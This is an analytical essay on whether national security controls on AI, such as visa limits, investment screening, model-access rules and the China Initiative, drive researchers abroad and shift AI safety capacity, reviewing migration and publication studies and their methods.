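# Do national security controls on AI drive researchers abroad and redistribute safety capacity?

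## How a security rule can move researchers, and what safety capacity means

National security controls on AI are government rules, justified by security, that limit who may enter or leave a country, invest in its AI companies, work on its AI models or use them. The United States and China have both added such rules since 2018. The United States has restricted visas, reviewed cross-border investments and required licences before some foreigners may see sensitive technology. China also reviews investments, and requires some AI researchers to ask permission before they travel abroad. Much of this regulation now concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as labs, build these models, and the American labs recruit from all over the world.

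A rule aimed at a rival government can affect an individual engineer, who may decide to work somewhere else. People disagree about whether this happens often enough to matter and whether the ability to keep AI safe moves with the engineer.

Supporters of strict controls begin with the risk of theft. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. An employee who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that a computer needs to run it, could give another state the product of years of work.

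Critics mostly accept that the danger is real. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, acknowledges theft and illicit technology transfer and wants tighter controls in sensitive areas. But Simon argues that sweeping restrictions reduce the flow of talent into the United States, push researchers elsewhere and speed up China's efforts to build its own capacity outside American influence. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a scientist whom the government denies a grant on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to look for another funder, which in a rare case might be a hostile military. The Federation is reasoning from the incentives of grant applicants in general and gives no count of how many scientists have done this.

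The American government has not settled its position on foreign talent either. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, President Biden's order on AI listed attracting foreign talent as a priority, while President Trump's did not mention loosening immigration rules. The National Security Strategy of 2025 said that global talent "undercuts American workers". *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a new White House strategy for science and technology promised to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security.

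People in this debate disagree about how many researchers a given rule moves, and which ones, but few deny that theft happens or that foreign researchers matter. Which researchers move is especially important for AI safety research, the technical work of finding, measuring and preventing dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI models. Foreign staff do some of that work, so a rule that makes a model harder to steal could also remove people who would have noticed its problems.

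### Controls on people, on money and on access

Some controls apply to people at the border. Visa limits keep out foreigners, which can shrink a country's supply of researchers. Travel approval rules and exit bans (orders that stop a person from leaving a country) keep a country's own researchers in, at least until ambitious students respond by planning to leave earlier.

Security controls on money take the form of investment screening, in which governments review investments that cross a border into or out of sensitive companies. A screening order can move a whole team without naming any researcher, because founders who expect trouble may set up the company in a country where foreign investors can fund it.

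Access controls determine who may work on a model or use it. American law has had a version of this for decades, called the deemed export. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside an office in California (Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026). A foreign national is a person who is not a citizen, though some American rules exempt permanent residents. In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended the idea to entire models when it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two Anthropic models, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026).

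A government can tighten one of these controls while loosening another. Just Security recommends roughly that combination, with labs free to keep hiring abroad and each employee vetted in proportion to the harm their access could do. The reverse combination also occurs, and a researcher with a valid visa can still lack permission to open restricted files.

### Leaving, staying away, being shut out, working from abroad

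When people worry about a brain drain, most picture something like a Chinese engineer at a San Francisco lab who loses permission to use the model she helped to train and takes a job in Shanghai four months later. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted on social media within a day of the June order that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI to go back to China, but he offered no cases, according to Fortune (2026).

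An Indian student with offers from doctoral programmes in Pittsburgh and Zurich might choose Zurich after hearing that American work visas have become harder to get. No American employer would lose an employee, so no record of departures would include her. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, told the broadcaster CNA for *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and early-stage entrepreneurs may move less. Li calls this split segmentation. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning roughly the know-how that people pass on by working side by side.

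A researcher can also lose safety work without leaving her job. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese chemist at an American lab keeps her position and salary, but her manager takes her off the team that checks whether a new model would help someone make a nerve agent. The change would not show up in migration statistics, but the team would have lost someone who could tell a dangerous answer from a merely alarming one. The legal pressure to do this is real. A test for chemical, biological or nuclear risks may draw controlled information out of the model and so release it to whoever runs the test, and American arms-export rules include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs would probably have to keep such employees out of certain weapons-related evaluations, though not away from models altogether. Of the ways a control can affect a researcher, this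 one affects safety work most directly and is the hardest to see from outside.

Finally, an employer may move a researcher abroad. For example, an American company that can't get a visa for a Brazilian engineer might hire him through its Toronto office and have him join the same team by video. He then works for the company without living in the United States. Export controls may still limit his access to the company's technology, since sending controlled technology to Toronto is also an export.

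### What safety capacity consists of

Safety capacity means the people able to test and correct frontier models and the access they need to do so. Insisting on that access requires legal power over the company, so it makes sense to count three parts of a country's capacity: skilled people, access to models, and law that binds the company. These parts can be in three different places.

Testers who know how to uncover a model's hidden abilities take that skill to their next job, but an employee's access to the company's models ends with the employment contract. The company grants access at different levels (the public product, a version from before release, or the weights themselves). Legal power belongs to governments and depends on where the company has its offices, computers and customers.

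If ten testers leave a Californian lab for a government evaluator abroad (a public body that tests AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute), that country gains ten skilled people but no access to the lab's models. The lab may grant access out of goodwill or because it wants to sell there. If it refuses, the testers can do only what their new government's law allows. The lab's home government may also object. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

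Moving researchers between countries can therefore lower the world's safety capacity without raising any one country's. A tester who leaves a lab for a place without access to models keeps the same skills but has less to use them on. Conversely, a government may have full legal authority to inspect a model but no staff who know what to look for. A company that relocates brings its people and models with it, and at least some of the legal power over them moves too. A screening decision that makes a company move could therefore matter more for safety than a visa rule that affects far more individuals.

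### What would count as evidence

Showing that a rule caused researchers to move requires knowing when the rule changed and having a comparison group that it did not affect, or affected less. Without that group, any trend already under way looks like an effect of the rule.

Britta Glennon's study of the H-1B, the main American temporary work visa for skilled foreign employees, is a good model, although it covers skilled staff of American multinationals, not AI researchers. *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how she compared firms that had relied heavily on H-1B staff with firms that had not, after the annual cap on these visas began to limit hiring in 2004. She found that the heavy users increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 percent more. Much of the increase was in India,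 China and Canada, and one of her examples is Microsoft's growing presence in Vancouver, three hours from its headquarters.

Her other test uses the H-1B lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Demand was so high in those years that the government handed out the visas by lottery, so which firms went short depended largely on luck. Canada was no more attractive to the losers than to the winners, so any difference between them must come from the visas. For every H-1B position that went unfilled, about 0.3 jobs appeared in a foreign affiliate. That leaves about seven in ten of the unfilled positions unaccounted for. Glennon told Knowledge at Wharton, her university's business magazine, that some firms may have given up the activity, though she had not been able to show it definitively.

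The lottery let her separate push factors, the reasons to leave a place, from pull factors, the reasons to choose another. AI controls rarely come with a similar natural experiment. In 2025 the United States put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B sponsorships at about the time that China introduced its K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers come without a job offer. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, warned that the two together could draw visa holders with doctorates away from the United States. That may be right, but if one of them moves to Shenzhen a year later, the fee, the K visa, a better salary or an ageing parent could each explain the move. Comparing destinations helps a little, because a push from the United States should raise departures to many countries, while a pull from China should also draw researchers out of countries that changed no rule.

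Counts of where researchers work can easily mislead about whether a security rule has moved them. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers doing AI work in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had made the opposite move. That ratio is a good reason to doubt that China's visas and grants have attracted many foreign researchers, but it can't show the effect of the latest American hiring limits because it includes moves from many past years. Growth in Chinese labs is also weak evidence that the United States is losing researchers. Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study, which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad,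 alongside those who returned after studying or working elsewhere.

Surveys measure researchers' frustration, which is weaker evidence than actual moves. In *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers, 44 percent of those in Britain and 29 percent in Canada called visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research in their country, compared with 10 to 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. One possible explanation in the paper is that the countries with fewer complaints had less unmet demand for foreign researchers.

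### Why the effect on students comes late

Students are the group a visa rule is most likely to deter, and the last whose absence shows up in the data. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, people on temporary visas earned 57.7 percent of US doctorates in computer and information science in 2024, and the median graduate had started the programme 5.7 years earlier. A student's decision to turn down an American place in autumn 2025 will therefore not affect the count of new doctorates until about 2031.

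The retention rate, the share of a group still working in a country after a stated number of years, lags further. The center's version, the stay rate, counts everyone still living in the country. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) covers science and engineering graduates and records where they lived on 1 February 2023. Of those who finished between mid-2016 and mid-2019, 73 percent were still in the United States. The rate was 75 percent in computing and mathematics, and 83 percent for Chinese citizens across all fields. These high rates are some evidence against a mass departure by early 2023 of people who had already settled. But most of these graduates would have begun their doctorates between about 2011 and 2013, before any of the recent controls existed, and the rates don't measure how many later students never applied.

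The center also asks new doctorate recipients whether they intend to stay in the United States, which gives a quicker but softer signal. *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*, which covers every field, shows that 72.0 percent of temporary visa holders intended to stay in 2018 and 75.8 percent in 2024, with a low of 70.8 percent in 2021. Intentions can change with the first job offer, and these people too had chosen the United States years earlier.

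The delay matters because any damage may outlast the rule. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University found that about 80 percent of international students stayed in the United States after an American AI degree. They also warned that even a brief rise in other countries' relative attractiveness "can have long-term and potentially irreversible consequences", according to Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019). A student choosing a doctoral programme when that warning appeared would have graduated in about 2025, so statisticians will not know until 2030 whether she stayed five years.

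## Where AI researchers work, according to three counts

Most of the evidence on where AI researchers work comes from conference papers, which list their authors and employers. The usual choice is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, an annual machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. The Global AI Talent Tracker series has followed NeurIPS authors since 2020. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff at MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up each author on LinkedIn and personal websites. They recorded where each author earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked at the time. The staff treated the country of the first degree as the author's country of origin.

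The first edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference, of whom 59 percent worked at American institutions, 11 percent at Chinese ones and 10 percent in Europe. Most of the security controls on AI researchers came after 2019, so these authors are a good group to follow.

### The Chinese researchers of 2019

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, did follow some of them. Both work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and Sheehan helped write the original tracker. Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from China and a post at an American institution in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

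That is a loss of a little over 2 percent a year. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87 percent over six years is close to normal. Because the sample is only 100 people, sampling error could put the true figure anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The result rules out a mass return of established researchers, but retention could still have worsened somewhat.

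Of the 87 researchers, 40 were professors, six were still finishing doctorates or postdoctoral work, and 41 worked for companies. More than half of the company employees were at Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Security officials worry most about staff who train or test frontier models, but Sheehan and Zhuang don't count them separately, so they may have left faster or slower than the professors did.

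A researcher's first degree is an imperfect guide to whether a security rule applies to them. The rules concern citizenship, and someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in 2008 may well have been an American citizen by 2025, no longer subject to visa limits. The count is also by employer, so an engineer who moved from Seattle to the Toronto office of the same American company might still be among the 87.

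### The 2025 conference

In September 2026 Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's centre for research on China, revived the tracker in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* The report compares the workplaces of NeurIPS 2025 authors with those of NeurIPS 2022 authors, rather than following the same people over time.

The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the study covers 10,280 of those authors, about 40 percent. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own histories. AI tools helped process the records, and people checked the results. The sample is large enough that chance is hardly a concern, but the results could still be biased if researchers at some institutions fill in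 their profiles more carefully than others do.

Ma and Yang found that 41 percent of the 2025 authors worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent and 46 percent in 2022. Of the 2025 authors, 57 percent held a first degree from China, up 11 points in three years, and 13 percent held one from the United States.

Ma and Yang also report retention rates, but theirs are the share of people with a first degree from a country who work there in a given year. On this measure China kept 69 percent of its researchers in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. The United States kept 89 percent, South Korea 77 percent and Europe 60 percent. The American figure is close to Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 percent, but it covers people with American first degrees, most of whom had less reason to leave.

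The increase in Chinese researchers who stay in China began before 2022. In the 2019 sample, 37 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions. That share rose by 20 points from 2019 to 2022 and by 12 points from 2022 to 2025. The larger increase coincided with the American limits on Chinese graduate students that began in 2020, pandemic travel bans in both countries, and rapid hiring by Chinese AI companies. Ma and Yang name the job market and the visa limits as the two likely causes, but they don't estimate how much of the increase each explains.

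Indian researchers offer a comparison, since American security rules on research were aimed mainly at China. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that nearly all Indian authors in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but one in five worked in India by 2022. Among authors from all countries, the share working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points from 2019 to 2022, to 42 percent. More researchers were staying home even in places that the China rules didn't affect, which suggests that part of the Chinese increase would have happened without those rules. The comparison is rough because the pandemic and the shortage of H-1B visas affected Indians too.

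Two Singaporean universities rose between 2022 and 2025 in a ranking of institutions by their number of authors at the conference. The National University of Singapore went from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking. If American and Chinese controls were pushing researchers into third countries, Singapore is one place they would be likely to go. But a university can climb the ranking by hiring researchers from California or by publishing more, and the ranking doesn't distinguish the two.

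### How far to trust the shares

The Economist used MacroPolo's method to make a separate count of almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers. It found 37 percent of them at Chinese organisations and 32 percent at American ones. Both shares are a little lower than in the Carnegie China study, but the Chinese share is again the larger.

| NeurIPS | Count | In the United States | In China |
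|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Talent Tracker, first edition, as given by Sheehan and Zhuang | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | Talent Tracker, second edition, as given by Sheehan and Zhuang | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Ma and Yang | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | Ma and Yang | 34% | 41% |
| 2025 | The Economist | 32% | 37% |

The two American figures for 2022 don't match, although Ma and Yang write that they kept the earlier method. The reason is uncertain. MacroPolo estimated a margin of error of 7 percent for its 2022 sample of 867 authors, so a second sample from the same conference could easily differ by four points. If Ma and Yang reused the original sample, the difference must come from how the authors were counted. MacroPolo recorded both the country where an author worked and the country of the employer's headquarters, so a researcher at Tencent's American office could be counted under either the United States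 or China. The American share fell between 2022 and 2025 by 8 or 12 points, depending on which 2022 figure is right.

The choice of conference is a more serious problem. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies, which release many of their models openly, may also encourage publication. America's leading researchers increasingly work at secretive frontier labs. If a researcher at Google stops publishing because her work has become commercially sensitive, she is no longer counted and the American share falls, even though she still works in the same place.

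The make-up of lab staff may also differ from that of conference authors. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, according to The Economist, while 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from a Chinese institution. The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which probably lowers its figure. None of these counts separates out AI safety researchers.

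### How a country can keep its researchers and lose its share

The American share of authors could fall this far even if 87 percent of an established group stayed, as an invented example shows.

A hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers, with 590 in the United States, 110 in China and 300 elsewhere, roughly the 2019 proportions. Over the next six years 77 people leave the United States, 59 of them for China. The 77 are 13 percent of the original 590, the same rate of loss as in Sheehan and Zhuang's group. In the same period 2,000 newcomers finish their training and enter the field, 600 in the United States, 900 in China and 500 elsewhere.

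The field now has 3,000 researchers. The United States has 590 − 77 + 600 = 1,113 of them, or 37 percent, and China has 110 + 59 + 900 = 1,069, or 36 percent. The American share has fallen by 22 percentage points even though the number of researchers in the United States has almost doubled.

If nobody had left, the United States would have 1,190 of the 3,000, or 40 percent. Departures therefore account for less than 3 of the 22 points, and the newcomers account for the rest. If 154 people had left instead of 77, the share would still be about 35 percent.

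The real conference grew even faster than the invented field, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025, so most of the 2025 authors must be people who weren't in the 2019 count. The example ignores that a conference has a new list of authors each year, so established researchers who stop publishing drop out of the count.

These counts don't rule out an effect from the security rules. A student in Hangzhou who couldn't get an American visa in 2021 and began a doctorate at Zhejiang University instead would be one of the 900 newcomers in China. Sheehan and Zhuang are also more worried about arrivals than departures. Measuring how much the rules matter would require knowing how many of the 2,000 newcomers would have been in the United States without them. That number might be 650 or 800, but none of these studies estimates it.

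There is also some evidence that departures have increased. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China in 2019, and 28 percent in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 percent because The Economist counted people with degrees from any foreign country, including those who went home as soon as they graduated, while Sheehan and Zhuang began with people already publishing from American institutions. Together, the results suggest that recent graduates are returning more often than people with settled careers.

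A much wider count, *talent in talent out* by the European think tank interface, tracks more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals. In this count, the share of US workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 percent in 2021 to nearly 6 percent by 2025. But the data leave out China's domestic workforce, so they are a poor guide to whether any of these workers moved there.

### What "30 to 1" counts

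The 30 to 1 ratio that The Straits Times reported comes from the Carnegie China study. The 30 are Chinese researchers in the United States, but journalists have described the one in China differently. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described someone who had moved from the United States to China, which a reader could easily take to mean that only one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay. The Straits Times wrote of "the opposite journey", which could mean an American moving to China or a Chinese researcher moving back.

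Ma and Yang give the 2022 ratio as 46 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China, with origin meaning the country of the first degree. The ratio therefore compares two groups living abroad at the time of the count and excludes returnees with Chinese first degrees. The Economist's figures confirm this. If 28 percent of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned, fewer than three were still abroad for each one who went home, nowhere near 30.

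Under this definition, a Chinese citizen who earned her first degree at Berkeley and then went home to work in Beijing counts as a researcher of American origin in China. Some of the few people in that group may therefore be Chinese returnees.

The study's figures for "net gain" and "net loss" can mislead in the same way. Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China, which could be read as one year's migration. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* puts the American share at 34.2 percent, or about 3,500 people in the sample. About 1,350 people in the sample had American first degrees. The difference is close to 2,145, so the net gain appears to be the number of people working in the country minus the number who earned their first degrees there, whenever they moved.

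### DeepSeek's authors

Conference samples include few people known to have built a frontier model. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart instead studied the people behind DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American competitors in January 2025. Their updated study, published in June 2026 by the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers all 356 people listed as authors on the company's seven main papers.

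Johnston and Zegart could establish past employers and universities for 271 of the 356 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Eighty had held an American affiliation, and they were the most cited in the group. Thirteen had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them had gone back.

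The sample behind the 70.3 percent includes only people who contributed to a Chinese company's papers, and most people who do that live in China, so the figure doesn't measure how likely Chinese researchers are to leave the United States. A researcher from Nanjing who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Anthropic would have been left out. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who leave. That is true of the people in this sample, but Sheehan and Zhuang's study is the better guide to how many leave, because it began with people in the United States.

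The career histories have weaknesses too. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), the first edition of the study, took them from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in that edition, 31 had them for only one year. Fifteen authors were listed with American posts in 2025, at employers that included Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. Some of these posts may be real, but the catalogue has probably merged people who share a name.

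Not all the authors were researchers in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model listed 197 authors, and the company classed 30 of them as data annotators and 17 as business and compliance staff.

The finding about home-grown staff is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on who returned. The Economist also found that none of the core contributors to R1 had a degree from outside China. A security rule can't have driven researchers out of the United States if they never left China, although a visa rule might have discouraged a few of them from applying. The main American policy tool, control over who enters and stays, doesn't affect most of the people who built DeepSeek's models.

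### Senior people who went back

A few returnees can still matter a great deal. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who went to China, two founded companies, two took leadership roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. American start-ups now build products on these models and, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, often cite their combination of performance and cost.

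The average is therefore a poor measure of the damage to a country that loses researchers. Losing ten people in a hundred does much more harm if one of them founds a rival lab. It's also harder to trace a case like Yang's to a security rule, because someone with his prospects could have raised money in either country.

More recent returns have drawn attention because they involve frontier lab staff. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The best-known case is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent, the Chinese technology group. A second researcher with the same name left Anthropic for Google. Because they share a name, a careless count could easily record two departures to China or none.

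Returnees mostly cite work and family as their reasons. The Economist spoke to early-career researchers who had recently moved back from the United States or had gone back and forth. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms. But they said a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed these drawbacks. Ma described China's AI industry as "formidable" and its pay as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

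People may be reluctant to tell a journalist that they felt unwelcome, and someone worried about renewing a visa may say they left to be closer to home. The Economist lists visa uncertainty and suspicion about Chinese researchers' loyalties among the reasons America has become less attractive, and reports that some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel a need to make clear that they aren't corporate spies.

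## The China Initiative and the departure of Chinese-born scientists, 2018 to 2022

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme to stop China from stealing American trade secrets and technology. Jeff Sessions, then the attorney general, launched it on 1 November 2018, and it ran until February 2022. Prosecutors used it to pursue suspicions about Chinese researchers. Its effects are easier to study than those of later controls because there are several years of data. The studies cover scientists in general or life scientists, and none examines AI researchers separately.

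### What prosecutors charged

Sessions spoke mostly about espionage, but *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a small share of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Many of the others concerned "research integrity". Typically, a professor had applied for a federal grant without mentioning a post at, or income from, a Chinese university. Lying on the application can be a crime even if the professor never passes on a secret.

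MIT Technology Review counted 77 China Initiative cases and found that by December 2021 prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the people and institutions they had charged, with some cases still open. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*. The government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen, and many of those cases were dismissed. Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year after his arrest.

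The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran a campaign separate from the China Initiative. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 or more institutions, and that about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. Some of these scientists lost grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. Because the NIH campaign and the China Initiative began within three months of each other, studies can't fully separate their effects.

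Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a months-long review. According to WorldECR (2022), he said that grouping the cases under one name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Olsen replaced the programme with a broader strategy against several hostile states and promised to keep countering Beijing, so prosecutors could still bring the same kinds of case. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor aimed at the Chinese Communist Party, but it did not become law.

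American officials remain wary of research with China. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a 2026 survey of 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts. Of these, 68 percent unconditionally supported a research project with a German partner, and 28 percent did so when the partner was Chinese.

### Departures before and after 2018

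The best-known evidence on departures is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), published in PNAS in 2023. It uses a database of more than 200 million papers to identify scientists with Chinese surnames whose first paper listed an American address, and it counts a departure when a scientist's address later changes from American to foreign. Departures to all countries rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

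*Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the study, reports that departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. The study's supplement, quoted in Chemistry World, makes the weaker claim that a 75 percent higher departure rate coincided with the launch, which does not establish that the programme caused the increase.

Departures were already rising before the China Initiative. In the 2022 version of the study, moves to China total 691 in 2014, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, which is growth of about 11 percent a year before the programme and 12 percent a year after it. In engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI, moves rose from 196 in 2018 to 298 in 2021, or about 15 percent a year, compared with 9 percent over the previous four years. But 2015 was an unusually low year, and measuring the earlier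 growth from then gives 21 percent a year, which would mean that growth slowed after 2018.

Kwan uses the same data to show that 44 percent of the scientists who returned to China between 2000 and 2021 did so in the last four years of that period. Steady growth of 12 percent a year would have put about 40 percent of the returns in those years, so the figure is weak evidence of a sudden exodus.

The main weakness of Xie and colleagues' study is that it had no comparison group, and China was becoming more attractive throughout the period. About 12,000 Chinese students returned from abroad in 2001 while 84,000 left, and in 2019 about 580,000 returned while 704,000 left. Xie and colleagues also acknowledge that very few scientists have gone back compared with the number who stay, which fits the finding that 87 of 100 Chinese AI researchers were still at American institutions after six years.

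### What scientists said they feared

Xie and colleagues also helped survey 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of that 45 percent said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Even so, 89 percent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

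These survey figures are probably too high. The organisers recruited through Chinese-American professional associations, people whom the China Initiative had hurt were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the purpose of the survey. Prosecutors were not the only source of fear, since 65 percent of respondents mentioned anti-Asian violence, almost as many as mentioned government investigations.

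A 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li is more informative because it also included non-Chinese scientists. In it, 50.7 percent of Chinese scientists reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 11.7 percent of the others.

Some of the fear predates the China Initiative. In 2015, the government arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, on spying charges that it later dropped. He told Chemistry World that he once had 15 people working on nine federal projects and now has one project and one helper. Xi never left the United States, so a count of departures would not include him.

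### Students who chose other countries

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied early-career researchers. They used CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their education and jobs, to identify 129,223 people who began science or engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. They compared students with ethnically Chinese names to everyone else, before and after 2016.

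After 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student enrolled in an American programme fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, about 15 percent of the average rate of 24 percent. The fall was 5.7 points among students from the highest-ranked universities. Enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points, while enrolment in China did not rise. Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 Chinese citizens who would otherwise have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. This change was not visible in total Chinese enrolment in the United States, which did not peak until 2019, at 372,000, according to Simon.

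Flynn and colleagues found a smaller effect on people who had already studied in the United States. The chance that an ethnically Chinese graduate took a first job there fell by 3.6 percentage points, from an average of about 85 percent.

These changes began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative existed. Flynn and colleagues think the cause was a sense of hostility that started with that year's presidential campaign. In support, they show that enrolment also fell among ethnically Chinese students educated outside China, and that it fell more in Republican-leaning states. Refusals of student visas did not jump in 2016. In application records from two universities, Chinese applications fell sharply relative to others at the one in a Republican-leaning state but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state. Two universities are a very small sample, and people who post their CVs online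 may differ from those who don't. Still, the timing suggests that the programme was at most one part of the cause.

The same study found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8 to 11 percent less after 2016 than similar colleagues and were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. The estimate depends on the method, since the 2024 version of the paper put the drop in output at up to 6 percent, as Fortune (2024) reported. Some of those who stopped may have moved to companies that publish little.

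### How one comparison works

Jia and colleagues took more care than most to separate the effect of the investigations from other changes at the time. They studied American life scientists who had led at least two papers between 2010 and 2014. Of these, 35,140 had coauthored papers with someone in China in that period. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had worked with people in other foreign countries but with nobody in China up to 2018. Both groups did international research, but only the first had the kind of tie that investigators were asking about. Because the first group was defined by these earlier papers, it would still include a scientist who became nervous in 2019 and dropped her Chinese partners.

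Jia and colleagues then compared how often other researchers cited each group's papers. Here are the average citations per scientist to one year's papers:

| Group | Papers from 2015–2018 | Papers from 2019–2021 | Later figure as a share of earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had co-authors in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | 38% |
| Had co-authors in other foreign countries | 114.0 | 47.9 | 42% |

Citations fell steeply in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them, so a before-and-after count for only the scientists with Chinese ties would greatly overstate the effect of the investigations. Their citations ended up about 9 percent lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the other group's. After adjusting for each scientist's earlier record and for Asian surnames, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at about 10 percent. The number of papers in medicine and the life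 sciences fell by only about 2 percent.

At the start, the scientists with Chinese ties collected more than three times as many citations as the other group. This would weaken the comparison if the gap had already been closing before 2018, but it held steady until then and started to shrink in 2019.

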